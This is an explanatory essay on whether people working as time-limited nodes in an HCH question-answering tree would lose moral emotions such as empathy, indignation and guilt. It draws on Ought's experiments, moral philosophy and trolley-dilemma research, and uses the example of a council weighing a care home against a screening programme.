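# Moral emotions in deliberation split among people with little time, such as the members of an HCH tree

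## What is HCH, and what does one person inside it see?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering hard questions. A person receives a question and may hand parts of it to copies of themselves. Each copy may split its part further, then returns an answer to whoever asked. The first person uses the answers they get back to reply to the original question. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone could manage alone.

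Many of the questions one might put to such a procedure are at least partly moral. In ordinary life people bring feelings to those questions: pity for whoever will suffer, anger at a broken promise, unease about their own involvement. Inside an HCH tree each person has limited time, and hardly anyone sees the whole case. The question is whether people still have those feelings under these conditions and, if they don't, whether the final verdict changes. Almost nobody seems to have written about this directly, so most of the evidence has to come from work on other questions in moral psychology, neuroscience and philosophy.

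### Hugh and his machine

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post first published in January 2016, describes an imaginary man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

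The definition looks circular, and readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain goes on forever and no one answers anything. A commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that terminates, in which Hugh answers what he can himself and breaks anything too complicated into smaller questions, each sent to a separate copy. Christiano agreed in the same thread that without some such stopping point, the definition doesn't specify a single procedure.

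Vaniver used a mathematical conjecture to illustrate one full cycle. Hugh can't prove the conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he asks for each of them separately. The copy who gets the first lemma is stuck too and asks for smaller lemmas. Somewhere below, a copy finds a proof of one of these and writes it out. The proof goes up one level to the copy who asked for it, who uses it to settle the first lemma. Hugh, at the top, reads the three results and combines them. The copies working on different lemmas never talk to each other.

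A node is one person in the tree, and a subquestion is a part of a question that a node hands down to another. Every node is a copy of the same person, so those at the lower levels are not colder by nature. If a node feels less than that person would in ordinary life, the cause must be the node's situation: how little it reads, how soon its answer is due, or what the job seems to be.

### How long does a node have?

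Christiano's definition doesn't specify how long each copy has to think. Another commenter on the post, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think. He added that a node's clock must stop while the copies below it are working. For the node, the answer to a subquestion therefore arrives at once, so it has no wait in which to worry, as a councillor might during the week before a report arrives.

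When a reader proposed a tree with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day for each person, Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. He did not recommend those figures as a budget. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which adds up to about three million years of thinking, but nobody in it thinks for longer than a day.

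Ought, a non-profit that set out to test the idea with real people, worked with much smaller amounts of time. In its *Factored Cognition*, the reader imagines having 15 minutes, a computer and 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. The general aim was to solve hard problems by combining small contributions from people "who don't know the big picture".

In a talk from May of that year, Ought (2018) said that each of these people sees a question and a scratchpad for notes on the screen. The person can reply, edit the notes or ask a subquestion, which goes to somebody else. Nothing comes in from outside except the question and the answers to subquestions. Ought said that combining this isolation with a short time limit, such as 15 minutes, guarantees that no hidden state builds up in anyone's head over time, so everything the process depends on is written down for a machine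 to learn from.

Moral feeling is often a hidden state that builds up in someone's head over time. A limit of 15 minutes has little effect on feelings that arrive in an instant, but this design keeps out the kind that grows as someone gets to know a case and that they might struggle to put into words. Ought wanted transparency and had no objection to compassion, but the rule that provides transparency may also exclude some compassion.

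However, Ought let nodes pass pointers, references that the recipient can open, so a subquestion can concern a whole book without containing it. Nodes could also write to each other at length. Ought saw advantages in short messages, which are easier to automate and leave less room for a certain class of security problems, but expected the right length to be somewhat greater than the sentence or two in its examples. Pointers can also limit what a node sees. In one of Ought's illustrations, a node applies an operation to every item on a list without knowing or caring what the items are.

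### From a tree of people to a trained model

Nobody can build HCH itself, because it would need too many copies of Hugh, but it serves as a target for training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a method called iterated amplification, in which a human works with a model that at first answers at random. The human takes a question, asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before writing the next, and then answers the original question. The model trains on the pairs of question and final answer, and so learns to give alone the answers that the human could give only with its help. The human reaches slightly better answers with the improved model, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate how the human writes subquestions and composes answers, which saves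 the human most of the labour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) points out that with unlimited data, model size and training time the process would arrive at HCH, "effectively a massive tree of humans consulting each other". The finished model doesn't keep the tree, only what it has learned about how the tree would answer, so a bias in the nodes' moral judgements would presumably pass into the model, and nobody could afterwards trace it to the node where it began.

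The method depends on value judgements from the start. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. They split the top question into the usefulness of each design, its total cost, and a search for risks. Usefulness splits into the needs that each design meets well or badly, a forecast of capacity and use, and estimates of speed and delay. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. They acknowledge that combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how to compare benefits or which risks to accept, and they hope that the model will learn these along with everything else.

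The people a design would affect appear three levels down in that tree. Passengers whom it would serve badly are among the "groups of users" under usefulness, and people who live beside the building works are part of an estimate of disruption under cost. The person who makes that estimate can care about these residents, but encounters them as an item of cost, and someone else decides how much that item counts. The paper's experiments did not test this decomposition with people. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a fixed program in the human's place. Christiano and colleagues say that these results give no evidence about whether people can decompose real tasks.

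### Ninety seconds

Ought tried it with people in 2018, running seven one-hour online sessions over two months. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 hours of human time. In every session except the latest, participants had a time limit per workspace, usually 90 seconds. All but one of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The group needed at least one to two hours for a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, and finished only a few questions.

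The time limit did force people to break up the work, but it also led to what Ought called "frantic action", which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting text instead, for example by letting each workspace read and write at most 400 characters, or about 70 words. For moral feeling, this replaces one difficulty with another, because a person under the text limit can think about a question for an hour but still has only about 70 words of it to read.

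In Ought's other experiments that year, each participant spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of math problems solved by writing short programs. The participant then left, and the next one continued from the notes and code. People attempted 40 problems and solved 4. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving math problems by relay* that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. On one puzzle, 41 people worked in turn and failed, probably in part because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. A player recalled feeling "a lot of pressure" and sometimes opening a ten-page document that took all ten minutes to read.

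The figure of 4 in 40 probably understates how well the method works. Fifteen of the 40 problems had fewer than five attempts, and many of the players were new to the method. The relay also differed from HCH because it was a chain rather than a tree, and a player with enough time could look at the whole problem, which an HCH node often can't do. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient when they work this way.

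None of these tasks was a moral one, so the experiments don't measure whether feeling is lost or kept. They do show that people who had to make the idea work chose limits of minutes or seconds and a few lines of text. One practical reason for the short times, given by a commenter on Goldhaber and Evans's account, is that it is much easier to collect samples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. Ought later turned to arguments about film reviews, and then to programs in which language models replace the people.

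Researchers still study the idea of showing a human only a fragment. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a contest in which one AI system splits a claim into smaller claims and a second system picks one of them to dispute. They repeat this to a fixed depth, and a human then judges the one small claim that is left. The paper is mathematical and has no human subjects, but its judge is in much the same position as a node at the bottom of Hugh's tree.

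### The home and the screening programme

Suppose a council runs a home for 12 disabled adults and promised each of them a place for life when they moved in. The council could now close the home and spend the money on a screening programme that would catch a disease early in people nobody can yet identify.

Someone who took a month over this decision, visited the home and read the letters would probably feel several moral emotions, which are feelings about people's welfare or conduct. Empathy is feeling with or for another person, perhaps a resident who has slept badly since the rumours began. Indignation is anger at a wrong, whoever suffers it, and a councillor may feel it at the thought of a public body breaking its word to people who relied on it. Guilt is the painful sense of having done wrong oneself, or of being about to, and whoever has to sign the closure would feel it. These emotions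 depend on different information. To feel empathy, one has to be aware of a person. Indignation requires knowing who did what to whom, and guilt requires seeing a link between the outcome and one's own act. A procedure that leaves out some of this information could therefore weaken one emotion without affecting another.

People who worry about cold decisions tend to confuse detached judgements with aggregative conclusions. A judgement is detached if the person making it feels little for those affected, whatever it favours. A conclusion is aggregative if the person reached it by adding up benefits and harms across everyone and choosing the option with the larger total. An official who keeps the home open because the rules make promises binding, and feels nothing about it, has made a detached judgement without aggregating. A doctor who has watched patients die of late diagnoses may weep as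 she adds up the lives and votes for screening, so her conclusion is aggregative but her judgement is not detached.

Now suppose that the council puts the question to an HCH tree. One plausible way for it to split is this:

```
TOP  Should the council close the home and spend the money on screening?
 |
 +-- A   How would closing the home affect its 12 residents?
 |    +-- A1  How do disabled adults usually fare after a move to another home?
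 |    +-- A2  Which homes nearby have free places, and what do they cost?
 |
 +-- B   How strongly does the promise of a place for life bind a public body?
 |    +-- B1  What exactly did the council promise, and in what form?
 |    +-- B2  When may a public body withdraw a promise because money is short?
 |
 +-- C   What would the screening programme achieve?
      +-- C1  How many early deaths would it prevent in a year?
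      +-- C2  How many people would it alarm or treat without need?
```

Each line is all the text its node receives at the start, and fits easily under a 400-character cap. The nodes at the ends of the branches (A1 to C2) use only that line and what they know or can look up. A, B and C also read the two answers they get back. The top node reads the original question, as much of the council's file as time allows, and the answers from A, B and C.

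A1 thinks about disabled adults in general, and A2 about beds and prices. B2's task could just as well be about a pension scheme. B1 has to open the file and may find a letter to a particular man, but the job is to report the letter's wording. I think the gap between A and B is the most revealing part of the drawing, though a drawing this simple may not show anything.

A knows about the 12 residents but not that anyone promised them anything, while B knows about the promise but not who received it. Indignation at breaking a promise to people who depend on you requires knowing both facts. Only the person at the top node learns both, and by then each has been reduced to a short written answer.

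The top node could instead have asked another node to "read the residents' letters and describe what closure would be like for one of them." With a pointer to the letters, that node could spend its whole budget on the subquestion. So the structure of HCH doesn't by itself keep feeling out of the deliberation. How much feeling is passed on depends on which subquestions people think of asking, and on what a node can feel in the time and write down in the space it has.

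Two claims need testing. The first is that nodes lose moral feeling, so that someone given minutes and an abstract subquestion feels less empathy, indignation and guilt than the same person would with the whole case and ample time. The second is that this loss biases the verdict towards detached or aggregative conclusions. A verdict from people who feel little is detached by definition, so only the aggregative part needs separate evidence. It is the claim that a tree of such people would be readier than one well-informed person to close the home because the screening programme has the larger total benefit. That could be false even if every node felt nothing. The official who keeps promises without feeling anything would still vote to keep the home open, and so would a tree of his copies.

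## Why would a feeling count as evidence about right and wrong?

The official who keeps the promise without feeling anything may well be doing the right thing, and he only needed the rules to get there, so it isn't obvious what pity or indignation would have added. Philosophers who think they would have added something disagree about what. Some think the feeling is the moral judgement, or part of it. Others think a feeling justifies a judgement in the way that seeing a car justifies believing that a car is there. Michael Brady thinks that feelings mainly prompt people to look for reasons, and Peter Railton thinks that they store what someone has learned from experience. What a node that felt nothing would lack depends on which view is right, and a tree could replace some of these things more easily than others.

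Most of this debate is about sentimentalism, the family of theories that give feeling the leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) points out that these theories are logically independent. Someone can believe that moral facts have nothing to do with human feelings and still think that feelings are people's best way of detecting those facts. Feelings could also cause most moral judgements without justifying any of them. For HCH, whether feelings justify moral judgements matters most, because the purpose of the tree is to get the answer right.

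### If the feeling is the judgement

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that moral approval comes from, or perhaps simply is, a special kind of pleasure felt when one considers a person's character apart from one's own interests. He also wrote that "much reasoning should precede" the feeling, to establish the facts and draw the right distinctions. Jesse Prinz defends a stricter version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), arguing that a moral judgement is an emotion and a moral rule is a standing disposition to have such emotions.

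Suppose node B has to say how strongly the council's promise binds it, and he feels nothing during his quarter of an hour of work. On Prinz's view, he still has his rule against betraying people who rely on him, because the rule is a disposition and persists without the feeling, but he makes no moral judgement in that time. If he writes that the promise binds strongly, he is predicting what he would judge in another mood or repeating what people usually say.

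The simplest theory, that every moral judgement is an emotional state, seems too strong. Cullity argues in *As You Were?* (2006) that it must be false because people plainly do make dispassionate moral judgements, and that brain imaging supports this. Other versions survive this objection because they allow a node that happens to feel nothing to judge. A judgement might be a disposition to feel something, which the node still has. Or it might be one ingredient of an emotion, so that indignation contains the thought that somebody has done wrong, and the node can have that thought without feeling indignant.

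Even if Prinz were right, a judgement made of anger could be as mistaken as any other, so his theory would give the designer of a tree no particular reason to want anger in it. The theory does affect which feelings to look for. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) denies that empathy is a component of moral judgement, a necessary cause of it or a reliable guide to it, and argues that moral judgement depends instead on emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt. In the case of the home, he would presumably worry less about whether A pities the residents than about the fact that nobody below the top node is in a position to feel indignation.

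### Adam Smith's spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith says that we have no direct experience of what other people feel, so we have to imagine ourselves in their place. What we then feel is a weaker copy of what they feel, and its strength depends on how vividly we imagine their situation ("the vivacity or dulness of the conception"). A person wailing in the street makes us curious and uneasy, Smith says, but our sympathy is slight until we learn what has happened to him. So a message saying that the residents are very upset would probably arouse less sympathy in the reader than a description of what is about to happen to them.

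The spectator must take on the other person's case "with all its minutest incidents", and even then he can imagine changing places only for a moment, because the thought that he isn't really the sufferer keeps intruding. To judge that an act deserves punishment, he has to enter into the resentment of the people it hurt, and the test is whether an impartial and well-informed spectator would go along with that resentment. HCH nodes do well on impartiality, since they have no stake in the home and no friends there, but they are poorly informed. A node asked "How do disabled adults usually fare after a move to another home?" has no particular person to imagine changing places with.

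But Smith also described a case much like that of a node with little time. A stranger passes us in the street in deep grief, and someone tells us he has just heard of his father's death. We may feel almost nothing, because we don't know either man, or because we are busy and "do not take time to picture out in our imagination" what he is going through. Yet we approve of his grief, because we know from experience that such a loss brings sorrow and that we would share his if we stopped to think about it. Smith called this conditional sympathy, and thought that general rules drawn from past feeling often correct what we feel, or fail to feel, at the moment.

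A node that feels nothing could still report what it would feel if it had time, and could be right. But this conditional sympathy works only for misfortunes the node already knows something about. Almost everyone understands a father's death, but far fewer people know what it is like to depend on carers and then have a budget decision take away the home where they expected to die. Sophie de Grouchy, writing in 1798, thought that privileged people who had not been through the "school of pain and adversity" would lack compassion, since sympathy draws on memory. Every copy of Hugh in the tree has the same gaps in experience, and conditional sympathy can't fill them.

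### Feeling as a kind of perception

Philosophers who treat emotions as perceptions make a bolder claim for feelings as evidence. Christine Tappolet lists many analogies between emotions and the senses, such as their felt quality and our lack of direct control over them. Like an optical illusion, an emotion can persist after we stop believing it, as when a passenger who knows the plane is safe stays frightened. Tappolet holds that fear of a dog gives you some justification for believing the dog is dangerous, unless other evidence counts against it. Döring, in *Seeing What to Do* (2007), also treats emotions as perceptions, and argues that only emotion can explain how seeing a reason to act moves anyone to act on it.

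For a node, losing feeling would then be something like losing colour vision, to use the philosopher Adam Pelser's comparison. A colour-blind person can learn from others that a thing is red, and someone incapable of awe can learn that a landscape is sublime, though neither can perceive it directly. That is a real loss, but HCH is designed to pass information between people. As long as at least one node sees the wrong, it could inform all the nodes above it.

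Robert Roberts adds that emotions depend on what a person cares about. You are only sad about a broken vase if you wanted to keep it. This raises an objection to perceptual theories, because wanting something is usually a reason to distrust what you seem to see. If a rock looks like a gold nugget to a prospector only because he badly wants gold, its appearance is no evidence that it is gold. Defenders can reply that caring about the right things improves moral perception, but then they need a way to tell which things those are without appealing to feeling again. If emotions depend on what a person cares about, a copy of Hugh who sees his job as estimating the price of a bed might also know that a resident will lose her room and feel nothing, because at that moment he is concerned with beds.

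In a 2016 summary of his book *Emotional Insight*, Brady rejects the comparison between emotion and eyesight. If a friend says she can see a bull in the field, nobody asks her why, because seeing it is reason enough to believe it is there. But if she says she is afraid of the bull, it makes sense to ask why, and "because I am afraid" doesn't answer whether the bull is dangerous. Brady concludes that an emotion is never enough by itself to justify a judgement of value.

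Robert Cowan answers this objection for the perceptual theory. Emotions rest on other beliefs. Nobody fears a bull without believing that there is one, and when someone asks why you are afraid, you naturally cite the bull's behaviour, because your fear has made you see that behaviour as dangerous. So it is no surprise that people ask for reasons, and the fear may still justify something that those other beliefs don't justify by themselves. Whether it does matters a great deal for the tree.

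### A reason to keep looking

According to Brady, emotion captures and holds a person's attention, so that they try to find out whether things are as bad as they feel. His *Emotional Insight* describes a quick stage that prepares the person to act and a slower one in which reflection improves and corrects the first reaction. But people tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel, and Brady thinks they need good habits of attention to resist this. With those habits, emotion can lead to an understanding that they often wouldn't have reached otherwise.

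A node that felt nothing would lack the push to ask one more subquestion. This would be a worse loss in HCH than in ordinary life, because people in the tree find out only what one of them asks. Suppose Hugh, at the top, is bothered by the phrase "a place for life" and wants to know whether any resident gave up another home because of it. If the phrase didn't bother him, he wouldn't ask. He couldn't tell from the answers he received that a question was missing, and he would write his verdict believing that he had all the facts.

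A 2014 review of Michael S. Brady's *Emotional Insight* objects that the understanding may come from non-emotional states that happen to accompany the emotion. If so, a tree could provide that understanding without the emotion, for example through a standing instruction to ask who promised what to whom, and who gave something up as a result. That would help with the home. But a checklist covers only the kinds of wrong its author has thought of, and people often become indignant before they can say what kind of wrong they are looking at.

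### What experience has taught

*Moral Learning* (Railton, 2016) describes how rats build a mental map of a maze as they explore it. When a rat pauses at a choice of paths, activity in the map runs down each path in turn, and while the rat rests, the map comes to include shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks that people learn about each other in a similar way, by forming expectations, noticing when these fail, and simulating what they haven't lived through. He reads Hume's sympathy as a source of simulated experience of other people's lives. A feeling about a case may therefore sum up far more experience than the person who has it could list.

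John Allman and Jim Woodward use the example of a nurse who looks after sick babies. She sees the symptoms, chooses a treatment, and finds out whether the baby gets better. After enough cases she responds correctly at once, often without being able to say what she noticed.

Ought wanted no hidden state to build up in anyone's head during the work, but each copy of Hugh starts with the hidden state from his life so far. If he once helped an aunt through a forced move, a feeling could let him draw on that experience in seconds. A copy who felt nothing might know the same statistics about relocation but understand much less well how bad it is. So feeling may be most useful when time is shortest, as long as something in the subquestion triggers it.

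The nurse finds out when she is wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that moral judgement gets any equivalent feedback. Railton suggests that empathy might provide it, since we feel the effects of what we do to others. But through empathy we learn only that people suffer or disapprove, not whether their disapproval is deserved. Hugh's trained feelings could therefore be a good guide to how the residents would take the closure (A's subject) but a poor guide to whether the council would be wronging them (B's subject).

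### May's reply

Rationalists think this gives feeling too much credit. Joshua May argues that reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, produces most moral judgements, and that emotion at most helps or hinders that reasoning. In *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, May and Kumar (2018) define reasoning as forming new beliefs based on existing ones, whether or not the person notices. They cite a case in which a woman stirs sugar into a colleague's coffee, believing it is arsenic. Many people condemn her although nobody is hurt, so their judgement must take account of what she believed and intended. In another experiment, judgements shifted with whether a harm came from an act or an omission, whether the agent intended it or foresaw it as a side effect, and whether the agent touched the victim. The participants couldn't always say that these factors had influenced them.

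Experimenters have also tried to change people's moral judgements by changing their feelings, using foul smells, messy desks and disgusting films. The early results looked impressive, but May and Kumar report that a later meta-analysis found the effect to be slight and inconsistent. Brain scans that show emotional activity during moral judgement don't establish that emotion causes the judgement, because the emotion could come before it, after it or alongside it. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) finds no compelling evidence that they are either. *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?*, a review, finds that the two often occur together but finds scant evidence that emotions directly cause moral judgements. It adds that people reliably feel emotions only when the conduct affects themselves or others they value. The residents of the home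 are strangers to Hugh, so he might not have felt much even with a month and the whole file, in which case dividing the work among the tree's members would have removed little emotion.

The smell experiments are weaker evidence against sentimentalism than they seem, because sentimentalists claim that anger at the wrong itself tells us about right and wrong, not that a bad smell does. They can also ask why reason, if it works alone, should condemn so many of the things that already anger people (and, apparently, apes). May and Kumar think that philosophers should avoid the extreme version of either theory, and they describe feeling and reasoning correcting each other. Someone who believes in free exchange without exception may be outraged when a shop raises its food prices after a hurricane, notice that the principle permits this, and revise the principle. A copy of Hugh who felt nothing and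 relied on a principle of doing the most good would have one fewer chance to notice that the principle had led him to a conclusion he didn't want to reach.

If May is right, a node without feelings lacks nothing it needs to judge, but the tree may still be unsafe. Rationalists also have reasons to object to splitting a case into small pieces. People who can't name the factors behind their judgement can't write subquestions about them, and unconscious inferences that depend on seeing the whole case will get worse when the case is split up.

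### Working out the odds

How far a feeling should shift someone's belief that an act is wrong depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often the feeling occurs when the act is wrong divided by how often it occurs when the act is not wrong. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose Hugh has read the answers from A, B and C and puts the probability that closing the home is wrong at 0.3. Then he notices he is indignant. In cases that look like this one, he becomes indignant three times as often when the act is wrong (60% of the time) as when it isn't (20%). Out of 100 such cases, the act is wrong in 30, and he is indignant in 18 of those. He is also indignant in 14 of the other 70. The act is therefore wrong in 18 of the 32 cases where he is indignant, so his indignation should raise his probability from 0.3 to about 0.56.

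```
P(wrong | indignation) = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)
                       = 0.18 / 0.32
                       ≈ 0.56
```

His indignation has moved him from thinking the closure is probably acceptable to thinking it is probably wrong. Brady writes that being afraid of a dog can't by itself be evidence that the fear is fitting. That is too strong as a claim about probability, because the strength of the evidence depends on who is afraid. A vet's fear of a dog is good evidence, while the fear of someone who is scared of all dogs is almost none.

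Hugh's calm is also evidence, because in the other 68 cases he feels no indignation and the act is wrong in only 12 of them. When he is calm, his estimate should therefore fall from 0.3 to about 0.18. But this holds only if he would have been indignant at the usual rate. If working as a node prevents indignation from arising at all, he is calm in all 100 cases, the act is still wrong in 30 of them, and his estimate should stay at 0.3. He may instead read his calm as he would at home and drop to 0.18 for no good reason. Losing a feeling can thus bias the verdict towards whichever option the feeling would have counted against, as well as remove evidence. In this example that option is the closure, which is also the aggregative choice, but someone who would have been angry about the untreated patients would make the opposite mistake.

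There is no independent list of wrong acts to check against, so nobody can look up the true values of the 60% and 20% figures or train like the nurse. One could instead ask how well Hugh's first indignation predicts what he concludes after months of thought, which fits the aim of HCH rather well. But those months of thought would also involve feelings, so a sceptic about feeling wouldn't accept the result.

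### When the facts are already in

A smoke alarm is useful to someone asleep upstairs, but it gives no new information to someone in the kitchen watching the flames. Once you have taken into account the facts that caused a signal, the signal itself adds no evidence, which philosophers call screening off.

Hugh's indignation might add no evidence beyond the facts that cause it. He may become indignant only because he notices certain facts, such as a broken promise to people who depended on it, and his 0.3 probability that the act is wrong may already take those facts into account. Among cases with the same facts, he would then be indignant equally often whether or not the act is wrong, say 60% of the time. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so the probability stays at 0.3. If he raised it because he was indignant, he would be counting the promise twice, once as a fact and again through his anger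 about it.

If the facts screen off the feelings, a tree that passes on all the facts loses no evidence when its nodes feel nothing. This is the best argument for not worrying, but passing on all the facts is hard. A node has to notice each fact first, which on Brady's account is where feeling helps most. It also needs room to write the facts down. A node that has read 12 residents' letters can't fit them into 400 characters, but it can write "Reading these made me angry on the residents' behalf" in fewer than 60. That report would be redundant if the node above had the full letters, but when it has only a summary, the report is evidence about everything that didn't fit. The reader can interpret it unusually well, because the writer is a copy of him and he knows how easily he gets angry.

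A deeper sentimentalist answer is that some of the relevant facts can't be recognised without feeling. Suppose I am angry with you for telling people about my peculiar hobby. On Cowan's side of the argument, my anger presents you as having wronged me, rather than as having talked about the hobby, which I already knew. My reasons for believing that you talked may not justify believing that you wronged me, and the anger might supply the missing justification. Similarly, a node can write down what the council promised, when, and to whom, but leave out that closing the home would be a betrayal. If people recognise betrayal by feeling it, the tree has not passed on all the facts, and the likelihood ratio is above 1 after all.

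A rationalist can reply that the ordinary facts must settle whether an act is wrong, because two acts that are alike in every ordinary respect can't differ in whether they are wrong. The facts would settle it for someone who always knew what they implied, but Hugh can read every page in the file and still put the probability at 0.3, because he is unsure how much a promise like this weighs against lives saved by screening. The disagreement is over whether his indignation is sensitive to that weight when his explicit reasoning is not. If it is only slightly sensitive, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, he should move from 0.3 to about 0.39. No experiment described so far shows what the ratio is, and critics who think that particular emotions mislead would put it at 1 or lower.

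The tree might not lose this kind of evidence even if the sentimentalist is right, since a node that recognises a betrayal can say so. Relying on such messages can seem odd, though. Nobody minds if Nina takes a tax specialist's word on whether she can deduct her expenses, but many people feel that something has gone wrong if Aleksi believes that misleading people by leaving things out is wrong just because a wise friend said so. Alison Hills explains this by saying that Aleksi may have gained knowledge but not understanding, which includes grasping why the act is wrong and what would have to change for it to be right. Laura Callahan thinks that understanding also requires fitting feelings.

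For many purposes, the person at the top of the tree needs only a correct verdict and doesn't have to understand it. But to combine the answers from A and B, Hugh needs to know whether the promise binds more strongly because it was made to these 12 people. He can't work that out if he has only B's word that the promise binds and doesn't understand why.

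## How do verdicts change when people feel less?

The council's choice sets harm to a few people against a larger benefit to others. Psychologists have asked people about such choices for 25 years, usually through sacrificial dilemmas, which are invented cases where harming one person would save several others. Some participants feel less than most people because of brain damage, a drug or their personality. If weaker feeling makes people more likely to reach aggregative conclusions, these participants should accept more sacrifices than others do.

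Researchers call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian answer, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome. They call refusing it deontological, after theories based on rights and duties. Both words describe only the answer, not how the person reached it. Someone who accepts a sacrifice may have added up the lives, or may not mind the killing very much.

### The switch and the footbridge

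A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can hit a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you should. In another version you are on a footbridge next to a large stranger, and you can stop the trolley only by pushing him onto the track. Most people say you shouldn't, although the numbers are the same.

It is hard to find a principle that explains the difference. Pushing the stranger uses him as a means, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. But this doesn't seem to explain the verdicts, because most people still accept hitting the switch when the side track loops back and the trolley would kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. In that case, hitting the switch uses that person as a means too.

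In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene, Sommerville and colleagues proposed that people treat the cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch. They ran two experiments, each with nine people who judged 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. In some dilemmas the harm was "up close and personal", such as throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Others were impersonal, such as keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the rest had nothing to do with morality. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in areas linked with working memory. People also took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than inappropriate, as if they first had to overcome a reaction against it, but showed no such delay in the other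 dilemmas.

Greene developed this idea into the dual-process account of moral judgement. An automatic emotional response opposes the harm, while slower, controlled reasoning weighs it against the benefits, and the verdict depends on which prevails. On this account, an HCH node that feels less but reasons as well as before should accept more sacrifices.

Greene has since changed his mind about what the scans measured. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, Greene and Young (2020) explain that the areas most active in personal dilemmas belong to a network people use to imagine things that aren't present, such as memories and hypothetical scenes. The activity may therefore reflect picturing the victim more than feeling something about him. They also report that people who tend to think in images make fewer utilitarian judgements, and that disrupting people's visual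 imagery while they consider a dilemma leads them to make more. A node that sees only one line of text about the price of beds has very little to picture.

### Six patients in Iowa

Studying people with brain damage tests cause and effect better than scanning does, because damage can remove the emotion and leave most other abilities intact. In the 1990s Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. These patients made poor decisions in their own lives but usually did well on standard tests, including tests of moral reasoning. They also did badly in a gambling game designed to resemble risky real-life decisions, and measurements of their bodily reactions suggested that the problem was emotional.

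Damasio then joined a study of how such patients judge moral dilemmas. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six of them with 12 people whose brain damage was elsewhere and 12 with no damage. The six had normal moods and mostly intact intellects. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated five as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. Everyone read 50 scenarios at their own pace, then had up to 25 seconds to answer each question.

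The patients answered much like everyone else when the dilemma was impersonal or not moral. They differed on 13 personal dilemmas that divide healthy people, such as whether to smother your own baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding. The odds that a patient would accept the harm in these dilemmas were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people accepted 30% of such sacrifices, for example, patients would accept about 67%. This difference is large, but with so few people it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

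*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven other patients with 12 healthy people and found much the same. The patients also accepted personal harms more quickly. Greene and Young's review adds that people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease known to blunt emotion, are unusually likely to approve of pushing the stranger off the footbridge.

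The patients still cared about right and wrong. Koenigs and colleagues also used eight personal dilemmas on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether to abandon your baby because looking after it is a burden. All six patients refused every time. The researchers suggest that such patients still know the rules, including one against harming people and one in favour of the greater good. Knowing the rules is enough when they agree, but when they conflict, most people's feelings help them decide, and these patients have little feeling to guide them.

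If a node with little feeling resembles these patients, its answers should change only when it faces a conflict of this kind. In the drawing of the council's question, only the top node faces one. B knows nothing about the lives that screening would save, so it can't favor the option with the better total. Loss of feeling might still lead B to describe the promise as weaker than it is. The top node would then read that description next to a figure for early deaths and draw the aggregative conclusion.

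The damage did not change verdicts on impersonal dilemmas, which gives less reason to worry about the tree. Greene and colleagues' impersonal cases included voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than its alternatives. Voting to close a home seems much more like that than like pushing a man off a bridge. If the comparison holds, people who feel very little would decide the council's question in about the same way as everyone else, perhaps because everyone else feels little about such questions too.

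However, the home also involves a special obligation to particular people, which the trolley cases leave out. Greene and Young mention patients with the same damage who made more utilitarian judgements when duty to family conflicted with the greater good, such as in a choice between a sister and five strangers. A promise of a place for life may be more like a duty to a sister than a rule about trolleys, though nobody seems to have tested patients on promises by public bodies.

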